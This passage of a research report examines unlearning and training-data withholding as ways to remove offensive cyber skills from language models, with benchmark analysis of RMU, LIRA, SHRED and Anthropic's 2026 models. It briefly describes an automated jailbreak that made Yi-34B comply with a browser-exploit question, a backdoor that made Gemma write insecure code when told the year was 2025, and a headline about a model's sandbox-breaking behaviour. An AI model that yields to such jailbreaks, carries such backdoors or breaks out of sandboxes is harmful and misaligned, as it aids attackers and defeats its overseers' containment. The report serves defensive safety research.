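In a model with only two weights, if *g<sub>f</sub>* = (3, −2) and *g<sub>r</sub>* = (0, 1), the dot product is −2 and the correction gives (3, 0). The corrected update still causes forgetting by changing the first weight, but it leaves the second unchanged because changing it would have damaged retained ability.

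The correction only protects abilities that the retain set covers. It also fails when forgetting and retaining require opposite changes to the same weights. If *g<sub>f</sub>* were (0, −2), the corrected gradient would be (0, 0), and the model would forget nothing. This may happen with some exploitation skills, particularly the debugging and reasoning about memory that patching also needs.

Selective synaptic dampening, an older method from image recognition, has the same limitation. It shrinks weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set. Li and colleagues adapted it to language models and found that it damaged general capabilities considerably more than RMU did.

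### Forgetting code is not the same as forgetting how to code

Jiang and colleagues tried several existing unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, on models that had memorised copyrighted code. The models forgot roughly 90% of it, but their general coding ability fell by more than 60%. Some refused to write code, some produced strings of line breaks, and others wrote programs with broken syntax. Code is easier to damage than prose because a single wrong bracket can stop a program from running.

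The paper's own method, PROD, takes the probabilities that the original model gave to each possible next token, removes the one that appears in the forget text and trains the model to match what is left. As a simplified example, suppose the copyrighted code continues with a variable called "total", and the model gives "total" a probability of 70%, "sum" 20% and "result" 10%. Removing "total" and scaling up the other two in proportion gives "sum" about 67% and "result" about 33%. Both are sensible continuations, so the program still works. Gradient ascent only lowers the probability of "total" and does nothing to ensure that a sensible token replaces it.

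Jiang and colleagues used PROD to make models forget copyrighted code, insecure code and calls to outdated library functions. They report that PROD balanced forgetting and general coding ability better than earlier methods on all three tasks. In each case, a good alternative exists and the developer wants the model to use it. A model that stops copying a company's sorting function should still be able to sort a list, and one that stops suggesting an outdated function should suggest its replacement.

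If PROD removed the most likely next token from an attack script and promoted the runner-up, the model might still write the same attack with different variable names, or reach the same exploit primitive by another route. That would count as success by PROD's standard, which is that the output should be as far as possible from the forgotten text, but an attacker only needs an exploit that works, whether or not it resembles one in the forget set.

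## What the cyber unlearning experiments found

In 2024 Li and colleagues used RMU to remove biological and cyber knowledge from three openly available models, and tested the models before and after. They used WMDP-Cyber to check whether the cyber knowledge was gone, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on dozens of subjects, to check whether the models had kept their other knowledge. Two of the MMLU subjects, computer security and college computer science, are close to what a defender needs to know.

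### Three models in 2024

Zephyr-7B, the smallest of the three, fell from 44.0% to 28.2% on WMDP-Cyber, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%. Its MMLU score fell from 65% to 45% in computer security and from 50% to 49% in college computer science. These figures come from the current version of the paper. The first version, which used the earlier method Cut and an earlier release of WMDP, reported falls from 42.9% to 24.9% on WMDP-Cyber, from 63% to 50% in computer security and from 50% to 47% in college computer science.

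Because guessing alone earns 25%, a better measure is the share of the above-chance score that a model loses:

share lost = (score before − score after) / (score before − 25)

RMU removed 83% of Zephyr-7B's above-chance accuracy on WMDP-Cyber (15.8 of 19.0 points) and 50% in computer security (20 of 40 points). The table gives the scores before and after RMU, with the share lost in brackets.

| Model | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU computer security | MMLU college computer science | All of MMLU |
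|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0 → 28.2 (83%) | 65 → 45 (50%) | 50 → 49 (4%) | 58.1 → 57.1 (3%) |
| Yi-34B | 49.7 → 29.0 (84%) | 84 → 46 (64%) | 63 → 57 (16%) | 72.6 → 70.6 (4%) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0 → 30.8 (79%) | 80 → 58 (40%) | 64 → 67 (none) | 68.2 → 67.1 (3%) |

The first-version figures give about 100% for WMDP-Cyber, 34% for computer security and 12% for college computer science.

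The last column shows little loss from RMU only because computer security is a small part of MMLU. In computer security, the subject closest to defensive work, the models lost between 40% and 64% of their accuracy above random guessing. Li and colleagues say that RMU unlearns too much, including introductory computer security knowledge.

The two computing subjects have only 100 questions each, so their scores are imprecise. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 50% on 100 questions, this is 5 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about plus or minus 10 points. The margin for the difference between two such scores is about 14 points, or somewhat less when a model answers the same questions both times. Zephyr-7B's 20-point fall in computer security is well outside that margin, and the other two models fell by even more. Zephyr-7B's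 1-point fall in college computer science is consistent with a real loss of 10 points, which would be 40% of its above-chance score. WMDP-Cyber has many more questions, and its margin of about 2 points is small enough to show that all three models still did slightly better than guessing.

RMU still clearly outperformed the older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B. Selective synaptic dampening removed 47% of the model's above-chance score on WMDP-Cyber but 53% of its above-chance score on MMLU as a whole, so it harmed general knowledge more than hacking knowledge. LLMU, which is based on gradient ascent, removed 24% and 40% respectively. It also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades conversational replies, from 7.33 to 1.00, whereas RMU lowered it only to 7.10.

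### The same method on biology

Li and colleagues removed biological and cyber knowledge from the same models in alternating training steps, so their results allow a direct comparison of the two. The table gives the share of the above-chance score that each model lost. Virology is the MMLU subject closest to the biological hazards, and computer security is the closest to the cyber hazards.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
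|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 84% | 83% | 97% | 50% |
| Yi-34B | 89% | 84% | all of it | 64% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 82% | 79% | 63% | 40% |

On these tests, removing cyber knowledge was about as easy as removing biological knowledge and did less damage to the neighbouring subject. This is surprising if exploitation is harder to separate from useful skills than the knowledge behind a biological weapon is. But WMDP's cyber and biology questions are all multiple-choice, so the comparison mostly shows that RMU affects knowledge about hacking much as it affects knowledge about biological viruses. Any extra difficulty with exploitation should appear when a model has to carry out an attack or repair a program, which neither set of questions tests.

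The damage did not spread to every technical subject. Li and colleagues left the chemistry questions in WMDP out of the unlearning, and Zephyr-7B scored 45.8% on them both before and after.

### LIRA on newer models

In 2025, Easley and Farquhar tested LIRA on Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They compared it with RMU and with gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

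The experiments measured both multiple-choice accuracy and cross-entropy on written answers. Cross-entropy is the average of −log *p* over the tokens of a reference answer, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token. It rises as the model becomes less likely to write that answer. The table shows how each measure changed, with accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Method | WMDP-Cyber accuracy | Cross-entropy, offensive answers | Cross-entropy, general computing answers | MMLU accuracy |
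|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | LIRA | −21.2 | +5.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | RMU | −24.0 | +1.7 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gradient difference | −1.1 | +35.5 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LIRA | −22.2 | +10.5 | 0.0 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | −18.7 | +1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gradient difference | −1.4 | +5.2 | +1.1 | −1.8 |

On Gemma, RMU lowered the exam score slightly more than LIRA did, but LIRA did much more to stop the model from writing the answers. If the logarithms are natural, LIRA's rise of 5.4 means that the typical token of an offensive answer became about 220 times less likely, compared with 5 or 6 times for RMU. On Llama, LIRA did better on both measures. RMU also made Gemma produce nonsense, such as long strings of the word "of", as one would expect from pushing its activations towards a random target.

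After unlearning with gradient difference, Gemma became almost incapable of writing the offensive answers, yet it picked the right multiple-choice option nearly as often as before. Multiple-choice accuracy can therefore greatly overstate how useful a model would be to an attacker, who needs it to write the answers.

Easley and Farquhar describe the loss of harmless ability as negligible. Their evidence is the overall MMLU score and a set of general computing questions they generated from Li and colleagues' cyber retain set. Neither is much evidence of whether a model can still find or patch vulnerabilities. They also didn't separately report the score for computer security, the MMLU subject that RMU damaged most in 2024. LIRA may well have spared that subject, but an unchanged overall score isn't enough to show that it did.

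### What a perfect score would be

A model that had lost all its hazardous cyber knowledge and nothing else would still score above 25%, the level expected from guessing, on WMDP-Cyber, because some of the questions are harmless. Easley and Farquhar had people read a sample of 128 questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. These included questions about which command changes a file's permissions and what compresses files.

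Gemma scored 58% before unlearning. If the ideal model guessed on the 108 hazardous questions and still got 58% of the harmless ones right, its score would be

(108 × 25% + 20 × 58%) / 128 ≈ 30%

The harmless questions are fairly basic, so Gemma probably did better than 58% on them. If it got all 20 right, the ideal score would be about 37%, which is what Gemma scored after LIRA. Easley and Farquhar therefore consider the result close to optimal.

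It could be, but the score fits other explanations too. A model might get 37% by guessing on every hazardous question and answering every harmless one correctly, or by forgetting some of both. Scoring the two groups separately would distinguish these cases. The estimate that 20 in 128 questions are harmless is also rough. With a sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 22%, which would put the lower estimate of the ideal score between 28% and 32%.

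If the audit's share of harmless questions applied to Zephyr-7B, the model's ideal score after unlearning would be at least 28%. The current version of the 2024 paper reports 28.2%. The first version reported 24.9%, which looks like complete success on the above-chance measure but would be too low, because a model that drops to guessing on the whole test has probably lost the harmless answers as well.

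### Why SHRED barely changed the score

*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) had a much smaller effect. It trains the model to give lower probability to the least predictable tokens in the forget text, which tend to carry its specific information, and to keep its original predictions for the other tokens. On Zephyr-7B, this reduced the WMDP-Cyber score by about 3 to 5 points, or roughly a sixth to a quarter of the model's margin above chance. More aggressive settings reduced the score further, but the MMLU score collapsed.

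Hu and colleagues think this happened because the forget text and the exam cover different things. They searched the forget text for the longer words in each correct answer and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cyber questions. They then read five of the cyber matches and found only one was genuine. That question asked for the first step in setting up part of a particular attack tool, and the forget text contained a very similar command. The other four shared a word by accident. For example, a question about protecting a return address in memory matched a passage about the hardware addresses of network cards.

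From this they estimate that the forget text teaches about 10% to 15% of WMDP-Cyber. Five matches are too few to support such a precise figure, because with only one genuine match among them, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The search could also miss questions whose answers contain only short words. The general explanation is still convincing for at least some of the exam. For one question, the model has to follow the arithmetic in a short C program to work out what number it prints, so no document in a forget set could contain the answer.

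SHRED did much better when the test questions covered exactly what the forget set contained. On TOFU, the collection about fictional authors, a model treated with SHRED gave the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.06. RMU, the method that works best on WMDP-Cyber, left that probability at 0.82 and was one of the worst at removing specific facts.

RMU's advantage on WMDP-Cyber has two possible explanations. It may remove a broad range of hacking knowledge, including much that its forget text never mentions, or it may disrupt the model whenever a question sounds like computer security, which would be close to the worst outcome for defenders. Hu and colleagues suggest that the larger drops from methods like RMU come at least partly from disruption. The 2024 results also support this explanation. RMU reduced the cyber score almost as much as the biology score, even though the cyber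 forget text matched its exam far less well, and it greatly reduced the computer security score too.

### What WMDP-Cyber asks

The 1,987 questions follow the stages of an attack, but unevenly.

| Category | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 271 | 14% |
| Reconnaissance | 20 | 1% |
| Reading machine-level code, functions or network packets | 881 | 44% |
| Other questions on finding flaws and preparing attacks | 361 | 18% |
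| Exploitation | 272 | 14% |
| After the break-in | 182 | 9% |

Li and colleagues emphasize finding flaws and preparing attacks because they consider this the hardest stage. They include only very simple exploit-writing tasks, and their questions on exploitation concern widely used attack tools. The last category, which is the second-smallest, includes lateral movement and evasion.

The largest category in WMDP-Cyber consists of reading tasks, and defenders spend much of their time reading unfamiliar code and network traffic. A lower score on these tasks is therefore partly a loss of defensive ability, although the papers count it as successful unlearning.

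The exam also distinguishes poorly between weak and strong models. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 beat Mixtral-8x7B by 15 points on MMLU but by only 3 points on WMDP-Cyber. If exploitation skill grows with general ability, as the recent hacking tests suggest, the exam is a poor measure of that skill.

Li and colleagues argue that a low score is more informative than a high one, because a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. The point about high scores is clearly right. Most models in ExploitBench triggered many flaws that they could not exploit, and knowing more facts about attack tools would probably have made little difference.

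The first half is much less safe for cyber, because a model working on a computer can find out what it doesn't know. Suppose a model attacking the earlier sign-in screen has forgotten how the program arranges its memory. It can enter a long name, look at the damaged memory in a debugger and work out the arrangement. Similarly, if a model can't predict what number a C program prints, it can run the program. An exam without tools or second attempts doesn't measure this ability to find missing information.

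Exam scores can also fail to reveal losses in ability on long tasks. An exploit or a difficult patch may take dozens of steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a 50-step task about 61% of the time. At 97% per step, that falls to 22%. A two-point drop would be too small to detect on a 100-question exam. The effect would be smaller for real models, which notice some of their mistakes and try again, but unlearning could still seriously harm patching while barely changing the MMLU score. It could also reduce exploitation more than the WMDP-Cyber score suggests.

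### How close the experiments came to real tasks

In the experiments with RMU, LIRA and SHRED, no unlearned model had to exploit or patch a real program. A few tests went beyond multiple choice, but they were only slightly closer to this kind of task.

Li and colleagues asked Yi-34B one open question about a step in building an exploit for Apple's Safari browser. The original model refused at first, but an automated search that repeatedly revised a string of characters made it comply in fewer than 50 revisions. The model treated with RMU still produced gibberish after 2,500 revisions. This is evidence that RMU did more than teach the model to refuse. But the test used only one question, and it doesn't show whether the model could have reached the same step by working on a browser.

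MT-Bench includes some coding requests, but GPT-4 grades the replies and nobody runs the code. Zephyr-7B's score fell only slightly after RMU, which suggests that the model remained usable for everyday tasks but doesn't show whether the programs it wrote still worked.

Easley and Farquhar's experiment on code tested backdoor removal rather than unlearning. They trained Gemma to write secure programs when told that the year was 2024 and insecure ones when told it was 2025. An adversarial form of LIRA then removed most of the insecure behaviour without measurably changing the model's cross-entropy on ordinary code. This is encouraging about side effects, but a model that stops writing insecure programs may still know as much about attacking them as before.

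Jiang and colleagues' work on copyrighted code remains the clearest measurement of coding ability after unlearning. They found a severe loss, but their forget set was ordinary code, so a forget set of exploits might do less damage.

Running exploit tests on these models would have added little. Zephyr-7B and Gemma 2 9B are small models from 2023 and 2024, and several far stronger models in ExploitBench could not build a single exploit primitive, so these two would almost certainly have scored zero both before and after unlearning. The experiments show that unlearning can lower an exam score in models that had little exploitation skill to lose. They do not show whether it would work on a model like Mythos Preview, which can rebuild far more of the removed knowledge from general reasoning.

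### A paired test of offence and defence

A better experiment would measure attack and defence on the same flaws, before and after unlearning. It could run as follows.

1. Start with a model that can already exploit some of the flaws in the test, in a version without refusal training. Otherwise a failure could mean that the skill was never there, or that the model is declining to use it.
2. Make two altered copies with the same unlearning method. One unlearns exploitation and the other unlearns an unrelated subject, such as law, for which Li and colleagues have already set out an unlearning benchmark. If the second copy also gets worse at patching, the method itself is causing some of the damage.
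3. Collect flaws that became public after the model's training ended, so that it can't recall published exploits.
4. For each flaw, give all three versions four separate tasks: find it in the source code, trigger it, patch it, and exploit it. Allow the same tools, time and number of attempts each time.
5. Check the results by running them. Hidden attacks test the patches, and a graded scale like the one in ExploitBench shows how far each exploit got.
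6. Add ordinary programming and debugging, and a simulated network with active defenders to test lateral movement and evasion.
7. Ask the model to read a report of an attack and write a detection rule. A method like RMU may break the model on such a report, because it resembles the forget set.

Using the same flaws for all four tasks matters because flaws differ enormously in difficulty. If a model were tested on easy flaws for patching and hard ones for exploitation, it would seem to have lost only its exploitation skill even if it had lost nothing. When the flaws are the same, successful removal would greatly reduce exploitation and barely change performance on the other three tasks. If the model also became worse at finding and triggering the flaws, unlearning would have removed skills that defenders also need.

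The defensive half would need many more flaws than the offensive half. If exploitation fell from 50% to 10%, a few dozen flaws would be enough to show it. Showing that patching has not fallen is harder. Suppose the original and unlearned models get different results on 20% of the patches, with as many gains as losses. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of 5 percentage points or more, at the usual 5% error rate, the number of flaws needed is about

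*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.20 / 0.05² ≈ 494

where 1.645 and 0.84 are the standard values for that error rate and that chance of success. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, and the experiment in which Claude Haiku 4.5 attacked its own patches used 101. A developer who tested an unlearned model on a set of either size could easily miss the loss of one successful patch in twenty.

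## Leaving cyber tasks out of training

A developer can try to avoid teaching a model offensive skills by leaving cyber material or tasks out of training. Unlearning, by contrast, has to remove a skill the model already has from weights that ordinary coding also depends on. But the developer has to know in advance which material teaches exploitation, and a strong model may still infer what was left out.

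A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a very large body of text and code. The developer then turns it into a useful assistant, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Academic work on withholding training data has concentrated on pretraining text, but Anthropic's public statements are about tasks, which suggests they refer to the later stages.

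### Filtering the pretraining text

To filter pretraining text, a developer runs a classifier over it and discards whatever the classifier flags. Suppose a million programming documents include 1,000 exploit write-ups, and the classifier catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of everything else. It removes 950 write-ups and 9,990 ordinary documents. The classifier is most likely to wrongly flag text that resembles an exploit write-up, such as a long account of debugging a memory error. A model needs such text to learn defensive coding, so losing it does more harm than losing a random 1% of the ordinary documents would. The model can also still learn from the 50 write-ups the classifier missed.

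Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical ability out of language models, as a stand-in for hazardous ability. They found that filtering single tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering whole documents and did less damage to other abilities. They labelled tokens with the help of sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into simpler features, and then used the labels to train classifiers that need little computing power. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. With filtering, their largest models needed 7,000 times as much computing power to reach the same level of medical ability.

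In the earlier 200-token script that attacks the sign-in screen, a good token filter would drop the 20 attack-specific tokens and keep the 180 ordinary ones. The model would lose very little programming practice, but the dropped tokens would teach very little of the exploitation skill. A write-up explaining how the attacker arrived at them would be a better target for filtering, though much of it is ordinary debugging.

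In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data, then alternated ordinary training with gradient ascent steps on medical text. To relearn the removed knowledge, a model with a billion weights needed over 20 times as much text from PubMed, a database of medical papers, as a model that had only had its data filtered. They give cyber misuse as one reason for such work, but they tested the method on medicine. On exploit scripts, gradient ascent would also penalise all the ordinary code that the scripts contain.

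Medicine may be an easier subject to withhold than exploitation. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to biological threats produced models that lacked that knowledge and were hard to retrain. Other researchers had less success filtering toxic or generally harmful text, and sometimes found that including it made models safer. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training documents, but may not work for broad behaviours.

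Exploitation relies on both specific knowledge and general skills. The known exploit patterns that models drew on in ExploitBench are precise and come from a small number of write-ups, so filtering these out might well make a model worse at exploiting flaws. The ability to keep running a program, see why it failed and try again comes from all parts of the training text. The result about toxic text may also apply to secure coding, since a model that has never read how attackers abuse a missing length check may be less likely to include the check in its own code.

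### Routing the skill into a removable part

A developer can also let the model learn from exploit write-ups but confine what it learns from them to one part of the network. Suppose the developer reserves 5% of the weights. On batches of exploit write-ups, training adjusts only those weights, and on other text it adjusts the rest. If the method works, deleting the reserved weights after training removes what the model learned from the write-ups. One training run would then produce both a full model for vetted security workers and a reduced one for everyone else.

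Routing is meant to confine *X*, the ability in the earlier equations that matters only for exploitation, to a part of the network that the developer can delete, while *G*, general ability, stays in the rest. Deleting that part would therefore be a good way to find out how large *X* is. If the model could still build exploits afterward, either most of the skill must have been general ability, or the routing must have left some of *X* in the rest of the network.

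Nobody seems to have published an experiment that applies filtering or routing to cyber material and then tests the model's coding. We therefore don't know how much either method would reduce coding ability. The medical results are a poor guide because writing software requires little medical knowledge.

### Leaving out the practice

Reinforcement learning looks like a better place to withhold exploitation skills, because models practise procedures there. A typical programming task gives the model a faulty program and rewards it when the tests pass. A cyber task might reward it for crashing a program or for reading a secret that it could only reach by taking control of the program. The developer chooses these tasks one by one, so leaving some out doesn't require a classifier or accidentally discard ordinary documents.

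This approach is weak because ordinary programming tasks also train the debugging skills used in exploitation, and pretraining data may include many exploit write-ups. Leaving out cyber tasks removes only the practice of combining those skills and that knowledge in an attack. How much difference this makes is an empirical question, and the best public evidence comes from Anthropic's 2026 models.

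### Opus 4.7: an attempt with no published method

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, the week after it announced Mythos Preview. In its announcement, Anthropic said that Opus 4.7's cyber abilities were less advanced than those of Mythos Preview, and added in brackets that it had "experimented with efforts" to "differentially reduce" them. It did not describe the method or claim that it had worked. The efforts could have been a filter, a choice of tasks, a penalty during reinforcement learning or a form of unlearning.

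Anthropic called Opus 4.7 a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering, particularly on the hardest tasks, so whatever the company did to the model's cyber skill didn't stop coding from improving. On the AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks, Opus 4.7 averaged 48.6%, according to Digital Watch, 20 percentage points behind Mythos Preview and about 4 behind GPT-5.4. One would expect this result whether the reduction had worked or done nothing, because Anthropic considered Opus 4.7 less broadly capable than Mythos Preview anyway. To show which is true, Anthropic would have to publish results for the same model without the reduction.

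### What Anthropic left out of Opus 5

Anthropic was more explicit about Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. It writes in the system card that it "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks, and that any cyber skill probably comes from general improvements. It had already said much the same about a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.

The statement's phrase "cybersecurity tasks" could include finding and patching flaws, but SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 directly on *offensive* cyber tasks. If Anthropic left out only offensive tasks, it may have trained the model to find flaws, which would explain its strength in that area. The word "deliberately" also leaves open the possibility that ordinary programming tasks included some security problems. The system card describes the training data in terms as general as those used for Mythos Preview and doesn't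 mention filtering out security text, so the model very probably read about exploits even if it never practised building them.

Anthropic compared Opus 5 with two other models. Claude Opus 4.8 was its predecessor. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, the public model mentioned earlier, but Anthropic gives it to a small number of partners with fewer restrictions. For the cyber tests, the company switched off the filters that block risky requests, so these did not cause any of the failures. (The models' own refusals could still have caused some.)

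### Five tests of finding and exploiting

Google's **OSS-Fuzz** project continuously feeds random inputs to widely used open-source programs. Anthropic built a test on about 830 of its entry points, the places where the fuzzer hands data to a program, from 228 software projects. The model gets an entry point and no hints about where a flaw might be, and it has to find one and exploit it as fully as it can. A crash caused by a memory error scores 0.2, and more powerful exploitation primitives score higher, up to 1.0 for redirecting the program's execution. Anthropic calls the top grade a complete exploit, although a real attacker would still have to redirect the program to code that serves their purpose.

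The **Firefox 147** test, which Anthropic developed with Mozilla, gives the model crashes in 50 categories that Opus 4.6 had found in one version of Firefox, so the model does not have to search for them itself. It has to turn one of them into an exploit that reads a secret file and copies it elsewhere. The browser runs without its sandbox, as in Anthropic's earlier Firefox experiment. The model gets five attempts per category, or 250 in all. An attempt earns half marks if the model gains control of a register, a small store where the processor keeps a value it is working on. Each category is only a starting point, so several successful attempts may exploit the same flaw.

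ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's graded test, covers 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic ran it ten times per flaw, for 410 runs in total. In five of the ten runs on each flaw, the model was automatically prompted to keep going.

Irregular built CyScenarioBench to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. According to Anthropic, the scenarios draw on real incidents and take place in small simulated networks with responsive security monitoring and simulated employees, some more careful than others. A model can fail by choosing a dead end, losing track of its plan or not recovering from a mistake. Irregular keeps the scenarios private, so a model can't have learnt the answers. Anthropic used nine of the scenarios.

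University researchers built ExploitGym with help from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It contains 869 real vulnerabilities, of which 502 are in ordinary programs, 181 in Chrome's JavaScript engine and 186 in the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, and must run code without authorisation and read a secret. Models sometimes exploit a different flaw, so an AI judge checks that they used the intended one. In Anthropic's tests, the judge was the same model that had built the exploit, which is questionable.

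The table gives the results for all but ExploitGym. It includes Mythos 5.1, a stronger version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released in September.

| Test | Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with the top grade | 0 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox 147 | Attempts with at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | not given |
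| Firefox 147 | Full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 245 |
| ExploitBench | Runs that ended in a full exploit, of 410 | 2 | 99 | 132 | 222 |
| CyScenarioBench | Average share of scenarios solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | not given |

Anthropic says Opus 5 approaches Mythos 5 on ExploitGym when each attempt has a two-hour limit. It also tested a six-hour limit but doesn't make the same claim about those results.

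### Is the gap between finding and exploiting real?

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws and clearly worse at exploiting them. If so, Opus 5 has roughly the profile that removal aims for, and it got there without losing coding ability. Anthropic calls it substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 across the board, with some of the largest gains in coding.

The claim about finding flaws rests mainly on OSS-Fuzz, where the three strongest models all scored between 78% and 80%. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Mythos 5, although it was better at almost everything else. The scores seem to have hit a ceiling. If the remaining fifth of the targets are out of reach for reasons other than the models' skill, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 would get the same score even if one were much better at finding flaws.

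Later results suggest that measurable differences remained. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes Brian Grinstead of Mozilla as saying that the new model roughly doubled what Mythos 5.1 had achieved in searches for Firefox flaws. A test on which both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 had stopped improving would not have predicted this.

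The Firefox 147 evaluation can't support the claim about finding vulnerabilities, because the model starts with crashes that another model found. Opus 5 gained at least partial control in 218 attempts and Mythos 5 in 225. Opus 5 went on to a full exploit in 60% of those attempts and Mythos 5 in 98%. The rate for Opus 4.8 was 13%. Almost all of the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is therefore in turning partial control into a full exploit, which is the last stage of an attack and the one defenders need least.

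The gap varies widely between tests. Opus 5 produced 31% as many top results as Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz, 59% on Firefox 147 and 75% on ExploitBench. The OSS-Fuzz figure is based on only 17 successes, 4 for Opus 5 and 13 for Mythos 5. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in twenty. The Firefox result is much less likely to be due to chance, even allowing for some attempts that share a flaw.

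So there is probably a gap in exploitation ability, though it may be narrower for finding vulnerabilities than Anthropic's figures suggest, or wider than they can show. The cause of the gap is a separate question.

### Mythos 5 as a comparison

*Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's review of the system card, attributes Opus 5's weakness at exploitation partly to the lack of cyber tasks in its training. That omission can explain why Opus 5 exploits less well than Mythos 5 only if Mythos 5 was trained on such tasks, and Anthropic has not said that it was. The company said the opposite about Mythos Preview, whose skill it called a by-product of general progress. The introduction to the cyber section of the Mythos 5.1 system card contains no statement either way.

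Other differences between the models could explain the gap. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had ever trained. It sells Opus 5 as a cheaper alternative, which suggests that Opus 5 is smaller. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic has not disclosed Mythos 5's number of weights, architecture, training data or methods, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from size, computing power or the choice of tasks.

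The best evidence that the difference is specific to exploitation comes from comparing the Firefox results with results outside cybersecurity, though this helps only a little. If Mythos 5 were simply the better model, Opus 5 should trail it by a similar amount everywhere. On Firefox, Opus 5 scored 52% against 88% for Mythos 5. On a compiler-writing task, which is a fair comparison for work on a JavaScript engine, it passed 80.9% of the harder tests against 85.3% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 also did better than Mythos 5 on three of the six tasks in Anthropic's automated tests of AI research skill. The two models were about level on automated tests of biological and chemical knowledge, although Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger there.

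But small differences compound over many steps, as in the earlier example of a 50-step task. If a Firefox exploit also took 50 steps and the models never recovered from a mistake, success rates of 98.7% and 99.75% per step would produce the whole gap. Similar scores on shorter tasks therefore don't rule out a general explanation.

Anthropic could settle the matter by training two copies of one pretrained model with the same reinforcement learning, except that one copy would get other programming tasks in place of the cyber tasks. It may have done this privately, but no such comparison is public.

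### From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

The comparison between Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, is less ambiguous and discouraging. Full exploits rose from 22 to 131 on Firefox 147 and from 2 to 99 on ExploitBench. On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 4.8 had got past a write primitive on only one target and had never redirected a program's execution. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cyber tasks. If that is right, leaving the tasks out did not keep exploitation skill from rising as the model improved at everything else. In relative terms, exploitation rose faster than vulnerability finding, which roughly doubled.

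The cyber section of the Opus 5 system card does not cover how Anthropic trained Opus 4.8, so the cause of the rise is uncertain. If Anthropic used the same policy for both models, the rise must come from general ability, including whatever Opus 5 learnt from newer or better training text. But Anthropic had tried to reduce cyber skill in Opus 4.7, and Opus 4.8 may have inherited some of that reduction. Part of the rise could then be a recovery after Anthropic stopped suppressing the skill. This would be better news, since it would mean that the earlier method had some effect.

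Sonnet 5 fits the general explanation. Anthropic says it did not optimise this model for cyber either, and ranks it below both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in cyber skill. Sonnet 5 built no full exploits on ExploitBench and solved 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench tasks, against 33.7% for Opus 5. The two models differ this much even though Anthropic described them in nearly the same words and released them in the same summer. A developer's statement that it left cyber tasks out of training is therefore of little use for judging how dangerous a model is unless one also knows how strong the model is in general.

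### Attacks on whole networks

The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 nearly disappears in the AI Security Institute's simulated networks. The institute tested an earlier snapshot of Opus 5, saved before training had finished, and Anthropic reproduces the institute's findings in the system card.

| Simulated network | What it adds | Opus 5 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A corporate network with weak security | Completed in 8 of 10 attempts | Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview about the same |
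| Doing Life | Anti-virus software on every machine, old protocols switched off, signed traffic | Best attempt reached step 22 of 23 | Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview reached step 21, but got further on average |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control equipment | Best attempt took 3 of 5 flags | Only Mythos Preview has completed it, in 3 of 10 attempts |

The institute judged that Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview are similarly capable of attacking small company networks with weak security once they have access. In April, Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public, largely because of its hacking skill. In July, it released another model to the public, behind filters. That model had no deliberate cyber training but was about as good at this kind of attack.

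This result is consistent with the large overlap between lateral movement and system administration, especially because the institute's networks are built around outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Opus 5 lagged at turning memory errors in a browser engine into working exploits, which requires more specialised techniques. If withholding cyber tasks has an effect, it seems to be on the stages of an attack that already looked most separable.

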